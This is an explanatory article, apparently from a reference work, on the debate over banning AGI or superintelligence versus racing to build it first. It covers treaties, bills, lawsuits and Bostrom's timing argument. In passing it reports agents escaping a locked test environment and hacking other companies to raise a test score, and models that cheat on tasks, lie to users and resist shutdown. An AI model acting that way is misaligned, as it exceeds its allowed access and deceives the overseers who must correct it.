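# Should AGI Be Prohibited, or Will It Be Built Anyway? The Argument over Who Builds It First

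## The dispute and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build one, and some of the people who run them think the attempt could end very badly. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. One response is to make the work illegal. Opponents of a ban reply that somebody else would ignore it and carry on, openly or in secret, so the sensible aim is for a trustworthy company or country to build AGI before a dangerous one does. Others answer that it hardly matters who owns AGI if nobody can control it.

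People were having this argument decades before any relevant machine existed. It reached the US Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law against superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI. That month, Amodei asked his own industry to slow down, and President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would do the opposite.

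### The terms

The term AGI has always been loosely defined. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, it dates from 1997, when it marked a contrast with the "expert systems" of the time, which followed hand-made rules in one narrow field. Companies adopted the term in the 2010s and changed its meaning to suit their own purposes. One agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied it to $100 billion in profits. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). So someone who says that AGI is bound to come, or that governments must stop it, may mean a future machine or a product already on sale.

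Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. Legislative drafters have found it hard to distinguish AGI from ASI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, counted as superintelligent any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That describes AGI and arguably Astra, which OpenAI released the day the two lawmakers announced the bill. By September 23 they had changed the wording to a system that "exceeds" people across "most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

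On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, so the new phrase in a US government document can refer to something as simple as a spam filter. Trump may also just mean AI when he talks about winning "super intelligence".

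A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, as Astra was in the autumn of 2026. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Compute attracts regulators because the biggest training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can count. But it is an imperfect measure of capability because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same number of operations produce a more capable model.

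Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend and stay correctable. This is a problem because a modern model's behavior comes from an automated training process rather than being written by hand. The process sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. As Scher and colleagues point out, engineers can't open the trained model and type in a goal, and they can't say with certainty why it made one choice rather than another.

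Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) adds the condition that regaining control is very hard or impossible. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported that OpenAI paused its own model training afterwards. Amodei took the episode very seriously but described the economic damage as minimal. A failure of this kind would be loss of control in the full sense if people had little or no chance of regaining control. Most writers blame loss of control on misaligned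 goals, though *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone could also cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it.

### Four policies

A "ban", a "pause" and a "slowdown" differ in what they forbid and in what would end the restriction, though news reports tend to use the words interchangeably.

A permanent prohibition sets no conditions under which it would end. Sanders and Casar want one for superintelligence. Their ban would apply to both development and deployment, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for a person and a "corporate death penalty" for a firm.

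A conditional moratorium is a ban with stated terms for lifting it. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, whose signatories would lift the ban once scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The headline of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) omits these conditions, and many people remember the statement without them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is also a moratorium, though they expect it could last decades, which could make it effectively permanent for people now working in the field. The Sanders–Casar bill would both ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie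 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A letter from more than 1,200 employees of AI companies that July had asked for less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for government help in building the tools to slow down, should that ever become necessary, so someone could sign it and still oppose slowing down today.

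The last policy is no restriction, meaning no legal limit on how capable a system a company may build. Trump holds this position, and told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." The policy is compatible with a good deal of voluntary caution. A week after that speech, Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* in the Hindustan Times makes clear that the accord has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

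### Where a ban would have to start

Most current proposals for a ban name superintelligence rather than AGI. Their supporters mainly fear a machine that could overpower everyone, and many are happy to keep existing AI tools. But a ban that took effect only at superintelligence might come too late, because AGI could automate the research needed to build it.

If a system can do nearly all cognitive work, it can do AI research. Its makers could have it design a better model, have that model design a still better one, and so on. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues think it could lead from AI that automates research to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, which would give a government little time to notice, decide and act. So although their treaty targets superintelligence, it would halt progress earlier, before anyone creates an AGI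 capable of automating AI research. Casar also says his bill targets recursive self-improvement.

Some of this is already happening. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. Nobody knows how far this loop can run before something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits it.

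Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If that's right, a ban needs a wide safety margin, which would also prohibit some harmless work. The treaty's limit on new training runs is 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute DeepSeek used to train R1, which was not superintelligent.

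### The argument about who builds it first

Set out in steps, the main argument against relying on a ban goes like this:

1. Someone will build AGI whatever any one regulator does.
2. The outcome depends heavily on who builds it first.
3. So effort should go into making the right party first.

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made roughly this argument in a 2015 email, before the company existed. Elon Musk has used step 1 to explain his own part in the race, saying that it would happen without him. Trump stated step 2 in its simplest form at the White House in September 2026: "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." He added that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

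Steps 1 and 2 are not quite enough to justify racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world scores 100 if the right party is first and 40 if the wrong one is. A hard race that raises the right party's chances by 10 percentage points adds 6 points to the expected score, a tenth of the 60-point gap. But a race also leaves less time for safety work. If that lowers the score by more than 6 points whoever wins, racing makes the expected outcome worse. Anyone who reads step 3 as "go as fast as possible" is assuming, usually without saying so, that the gain from better odds is larger than the loss from less safety work.

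Prohibitionists reject step 1, the claim that nobody could stop the work. Scher and colleagues agree that a single regulator can't do much. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would hold only until the next contender arrived, likely in a couple of years. But they think the United States and China together could bring in or restrain nearly everyone else. Sanders makes the same bet when he points to Reagan's nuclear treaty with Gorbachev.

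Step 1 also has critics outside the safety camp. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "[n]othing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation changes what is profitable for companies. The AI Now Institute regards talk of inevitability as part of the sales pitch for AI and an excuse for governments to do nothing. It also doubts that AGI is near, which makes it an unlikely ally for people who want an emergency treaty.

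The safety objection challenges step 2. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If so, the 60-point gap disappears, because the careful builder and the reckless one get the same result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's best practice woefully inadequate for future ones. The dispute over step 2 is largely about whether any care a company could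 now take would be enough.

Many people deny both steps, and one denial supports the other, because every country has a reason to join a ban if superintelligence is deadly no matter who builds it. They are still separate claims, since someone could consistently think that superintelligence would be fatal whoever builds it and that a ban is hopeless.

Others accept both premises but deny that racing follows. Amodei, for example, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he still wants to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, and that coordination could buy this time without the United States losing its lead. Without coordination, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing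 on whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Mowshowitz adds that a careful company that stays ahead to set an example also induces its rivals to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks the example is worth it.

### Timeline

- 1993: The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argues that competition would drive countries on towards superhuman AI even if their governments feared it.
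- 2000: Bill Joy, a computer scientist, urges researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies, intelligent robots among them.
- May 2015: Altman writes to Musk that people almost certainly can't stop AI, so someone other than Google should get there first.
- December 11, 2015: OpenAI's founders announce the organization.
- March 2023: An open letter asks AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or else face a government moratorium.
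- October 22, 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes its statement on superintelligence.
- July 21, 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies.
- July 28, 2026: Employees of the leading AI companies publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier".
- September 3, 2026: Sanders and Casar announce their bill, and OpenAI releases Astra.
- September 12, 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, opening what Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, call a new phase in the discussion.
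- September 22, 2026: Trump tells the UN General Assembly that he will encourage superintelligence.
- September 23, 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil the bill itself.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and six executives sign the voluntary White House accord.
- November 30, 2026: Amodei outlines a law to pace AI development, and Casar answers the same night with a renewed call for a ban.

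## The case for prohibiting AGI and superintelligence

Most people who want a ban start from the fact that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Developers have yet to solve far easier versions of the problem. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick current models into producing material that developers tried to block, and that the models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users. Scher and colleagues expect far harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Aircraft designers learned from crashes, but a company that built a misaligned superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

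Scher and colleagues rank misalignment above the other dangers on their list. They think humanity would probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted cyberattacks or an AI-run police state, terrible as those would be. A misaligned system that took permanent control might kill everyone, either to stop people from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing goals that didn't include human survival.

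The rest of the argument is about how much risk is tolerable. In a 2023 survey at top AI conferences, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if someone builds AI that can outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, and all the answers were opinions rather than measurements. But Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent risk would be far higher than other fields accept. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Scher and colleagues admit that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, but defend this one as an exception.

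Someone can accept this argument without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of doom. Scher and colleagues expect some support even from people who don't worry about misalignment, because a halt would also delay mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI.

### The 2025 statement

The best-known demand for a ban came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

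The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg reported that they include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, along with Prince Harry, Meghan and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed.

Such a broad group could agree partly because the text leaves so much open. It doesn't name anyone to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, or to enforce the ban in the meantime. Experts disagree so much about AI that a stubborn minority could keep the first condition unmet for a very long time. The second condition makes the ban about consent as well as safety, since the public could still refuse superintelligence even if every scientist agreed it was safe.

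### How a treaty would work

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for a ban, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

The United States and China would run the system as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body that handles the daily work. In an emergency the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries would join partly to get AI chips, which members could buy and use under supervision but nonmembers normally couldn't buy. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has an awkward diplomatic status, so it could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation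 Treaty.

The limits on training depend on computing power, measured in Nvidia H100 AI chips. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with a few exceptions | More than two years |
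| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with a few exceptions | More than ten weeks |

Before a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to show officials its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then approve the run in writing or refuse it. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The technical body could make exceptions, even above the top limit, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

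Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they propose limiting the compute used to train it because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

The treaty would also control chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, though some small clusters would have to move into larger buildings. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Someone with a hidden cluster of that size could reach 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, which the paper describes as somewhat impractical. The paper acknowledges that clusters of fewer than about 100 chips may be hard to find.

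People could go on using existing AI models, because inspectors at the declared sites would be looking for new training. But if a model could already automate AI research, running it might help someone build a superintelligence, and governments would need much more invasive controls on how people used it. Scher and colleagues judged that models had not obviously reached that point in August 2025. A year later, Amodei described AI helping to build its successors, which suggests that a treaty without those controls may not be workable for much longer, if it still is.

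### Why the treaty restricts research

Limits on compute would not be enough by themselves, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take only 10²², and anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week.

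Governments could keep lowering the thresholds to match, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. According to the paper, such monitoring might be impossible and would be wrong even if it worked.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could undermine the treaty with little warning. An approach to AI that nobody has yet gotten to work might also need very few chips, and then counting chips would achieve nothing.

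The treaty would ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, including methods for spreading a training run across many small clusters. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips. Governments could not fund or publish prohibited research, or allow anyone to teach it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

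The authors concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is at least practical here because so few people can do the work. By their estimate, the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and governments could interview these people and keep track of where they work. In the United States, the restrictions would also have to comply with the Constitution. The nearest precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about atomic weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen comes up with it. Nobody knows whether that law is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it.

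### Enforcing the ban and ending it

A government suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council called for an inspection, the government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. After that, members could sabotage a project by hacking it, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Scher and colleagues would apply these measures to countries that had never joined or had left, because they think a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters when it left.

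These rules would be much easier to apply to a small country than to the United States and China, the two that matter most. An inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so either country could block inspections of its own sites. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but it is hard to imagine either country relying on that promise before bombing the other. To address the inspection problem, the proposal also calls for each side to use its own intelligence agencies and for every member to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

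The treaty would have no expiry date. The paper suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts had agreed on methods that would work for a superintelligence. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a single cautious project under global monitoring. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, according to the paper, but it might not be enough, so the agreement should be able to last much longer.

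Some AI companies hope to solve alignment sooner by having AI do the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may not be good enough at this research, and that stronger ones would be dangerous to build before alignment is solved. Researchers would also need to trust the answers of a system that might itself be misaligned.

### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has major drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, technology companies and financial markets would suffer, and foreign inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. The United States would also give up its lead, but they argue that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous than losing that lead. This argument will persuade only people who already accept most of their view of the risk.

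They give more attention to the objection that a ban would help authoritarian governments. The treaty would require states to track chips, supervise training and monitor researchers, and a government could abuse all of these powers. They argue that the current path is worse because, if a company managed to build an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also say that the US government already inspects nuclear plants and carries out extensive surveillance, and that shared international control and narrow legal powers would limit abuse.

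That is a reasonable argument for a ban that works, but if the ban failed, people could end up with both the surveillance and the superintelligence. Scher and colleagues recognize that the treaty might fail, and that leaders might have to choose between the danger of a covert project and the danger of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

They also consider whether the world could build defenses instead of imposing a ban, as it does with most dangerous technology. They worry that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are much cheaper than any defense against them. Even where defense would eventually win, attackers' AI might be ready before everyone else's protections.

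### Campaigners and legislators

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants a simpler international prohibition. In September 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti had made the argument at greater length that June in the magazine Persuasion, starting from national security. Miotti argues that countries have built their defenses on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons, but a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. Therefore, no government has an interest in building one or in letting anyone else build one.

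Miotti thinks a ban is enforceable because so few companies make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. Members of the agreement would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti also expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to make monitoring much harder, possibly within a few years, and treats this as a reason to hurry. Scher and colleagues would restrict research because of the same trend, which an agreement without such restrictions would have to deal with later.

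More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban. The bill by Sanders and Casar would ban it in the United States and commit the country to seeking a ban everywhere else. A new federal department would monitor frontier models from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command. The bill's prison terms resemble existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Casar said in a statement, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that the bill would also immediately halt some dangerous capabilities short of superintelligence, such as the ability to develop biochemical weapons.

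The sponsors define superintelligence by what a system can do, the approach Scher and colleagues wanted but gave up, so a developer might not know it had broken the law until after it had trained the model. The new department's duties would include supervising the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, but by then destroying it might be impossible. The temporary pause on advanced development would reduce this danger only while it lasted.

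Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Republican Congress was never likely to pass it. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, which may help, but the bill will die if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it even if it passed.

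Sanders had already proposed a less direct measure. His bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to committee in March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. This would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could still train stronger models in their existing data centers.

### Asking a court for a halt

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They want a judge to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

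California has no law against building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs rely on its ban on unfair competition, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and that the companies' AI agents have interfered with other people's computers. Another California law bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. Much of the rest of the case rests on the companies' own warnings. "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems," the plaintiffs wrote, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

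If the plaintiffs won, the court order would be simpler than any treaty and could take effect without Congress. But it would freeze the five companies at different levels, leaving the leader ahead, and would not bind DeepSeek or any other company outside the case.

State governments have asked for narrower orders. According to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued in October, partly to keep OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, which would amount to a conditional moratorium on one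 company.

Private plaintiffs have asked courts to restrict AI before. In 2023 a group of internet users asked a federal court to freeze development of OpenAI's products until the company met a list of safety and privacy demands, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. In 2025 a Hawaii resident sought an order to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI showed it had adequate safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's account in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The five companies could make the same argument in San Francisco, where the plaintiffs are asking one state judge to settle a matter of worldwide importance.

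### The cost of delay

The strongest moral objection to a ban is that people would die waiting for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, most from aging and disease, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a serious subject, nonetheless argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today should often accept a high risk of catastrophe to reach superintelligence.

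Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to a potentially fatal operation on a heart patient who will certainly die without it.

The simplest version of the argument takes only a few numbers. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. Suppose also that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old is now. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a given year, and at that constant rate a person would live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy whenever

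(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. Much of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would put the limit at 33 percent. That is still more than three times the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually no more than a few years. If safety improves quickly, there is soon no reason to keep waiting, and if it barely improves, waiting gains very little. Long delays make sense when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If death is close to certain and research doesn't help, the best choice is never to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept the whole model and still want a ban, at least while alignment research was making no progress.

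In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to move fairly quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before putting it into wide use. He argues that researchers could probably learn more about safety in a few months with a finished AGI to study than in years without one. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AGI because they doubt that anyone could safely hold such a system back while studying it. Whether a company could do that is probably their most important practical disagreement with Bostrom.

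How long a ban on superintelligence could last and still save lives on balance depends on the risk it removes. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and a rough calculation can assume, generously, that superintelligence would end these deaths at once. A 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of ordinary ones. A ban that removed this risk would therefore save lives on balance only if it lasted less than about 13 years. A 30-year ban would have to remove a risk of about 23 percent.

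So the claim that even a 10 percent risk is unacceptable needs further support to justify a ban lasting decades. Many supporters would point to future generations. Extinction would prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing, whereas a delay would only make them wait. Bostrom's calculation deliberately counts only people who already exist. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned to also analyze the question from a perspective that includes future people, and that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. His earlier work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile in principle if they make extinction less likely and future people count.

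Supporters of a ban could also argue that a company building superintelligence makes the choice for everyone, without the consent a heart patient gives to an operation. People would also choose differently, since, as Bostrom notes, those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than those who are young and comfortable. The 2025 statement's demand for public support makes sense as an answer to this problem, though a ban also imposes a choice on people who are dying.

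In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejected Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The harm from waiting also depends on what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would keep AI for drug discovery and diagnosis legal, and Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against aging could make a much longer delay worthwhile. He doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But the same delays would presumably also slow a superintelligence's cures, whereas in his models death rates fall as soon as it arrives.

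## The case that AGI will be built whatever regulators do

The case for a ban assumes that it would stop AGI development or delay it long enough to be useful. Some writers have denied this since at least 1993, and their reasons have stayed much the same as AI has advanced.

### From Vinge to the "AGI Sputnik"

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than people, after which nobody could foresee what would happen. He said he would be surprised if this came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that if it could happen, it would, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation give their owners such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

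Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result of building superhuman machines, and he doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. He also expected competition to defeat safety rules, since rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals. But he left open whether superhuman machines were possible. If single neurons do far more computing than most experts thought, he wrote, hardware might stop improving long before it matched the brain. He also believed that people could still influence how the change began, though they might not know which actions would help.

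Joy (2000), a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, along with some of the knowledge behind it. He conceded much of his opponents' case. These technologies would need no rare materials or large facilities, so small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, and people can copy ideas freely, unlike uranium, which has to be mined. He still thought governments could verify a ban through inspections on an unprecedented scale and scientists willing to report their colleagues, though companies and citizens would lose some privacy. He wanted to start soon because an arms race is very hard to end once it has begun.

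The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped to alarm Joy, answered him that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations. He argued that a broad ban would also push the work underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", and might give terrorists a monopoly on the deadliest skills. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that such a ban would leave responsible scientists without the tools to build defenses. He compared political objections to stem-cell research to stones in a stream, which the water flows around.

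Kurzweil did, however, support some narrow bans, such as a rule against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He called this "fine-grained" relinquishment and said that he and Joy differed only over how much to give up. His reply also dealt mostly with nanotechnology and biotechnology, so it is weak evidence about a ban that covers superintelligence and leaves most other AI alone.

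McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* that if the United States alone gave up AI, it would only encourage rogue nations to develop it. He thought a worldwide treaty would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament and be harder to check. Building a bomb takes a lot of infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas there are many routes to advanced AI and "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

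Joy had also suggested an ethical oath for scientists, and McGinnis saw several ways for it to fail. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they didn't share Joy's fears. Some governments would not let their scientists keep it, and industry would pay others well to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply could not predict which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous AI. McGinnis preferred public grants for AI designed not to harm people. He claimed only that bans would fail "under current technology and current geopolitics", and both have changed a lot since 2010.

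The "AGI Sputnik" argument, which people still quote in online debates, comes from Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They argue that some achievement in AI would make it obvious to the public and to politicians that useful human-level AGI was coming, much as the Soviet satellite of 1957 shocked Americans into a space race. Some nations might then ban the work, but others would see the benefits and continue, and engineers would move much faster than treaty negotiators.

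Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban before that moment would look absurd and was just as unlikely, because ordinary AI was already too useful and nobody could say where it ended and AGI began. They asked whether the US government would ever force Google back to the search technology of 1997, or stop a programmer at a hedge fund from replacing an approved formula with a better one. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests to distinguish AGI from ordinary AI and had reached no firm conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban after the Sputnik moment would come too late, though if progress stalled at that point, governments might have time to build a system of treaties like the one for nuclear weapons.

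By this definition the Sputnik moment has almost certainly come, since American politicians spent September 2026 arguing about whether to ban superintelligence or try to build it first. Sanders and Casar had to rewrite their definition of superintelligence within weeks, which supports the point that it is hard to draw a line around what to ban. But no country has yet banned AGI, so nobody has seen whether the others would keep building it.

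### Three ways for a ban to fail

Vinge's "someone else" could be a rival government, a secret laboratory or a few people in a garage, and each possibility depends on different things being true. People who think AGI is inevitable often move between them as if evidence for one were evidence for all. McGinnis, for example, goes from North Korea to the garage in two paragraphs.

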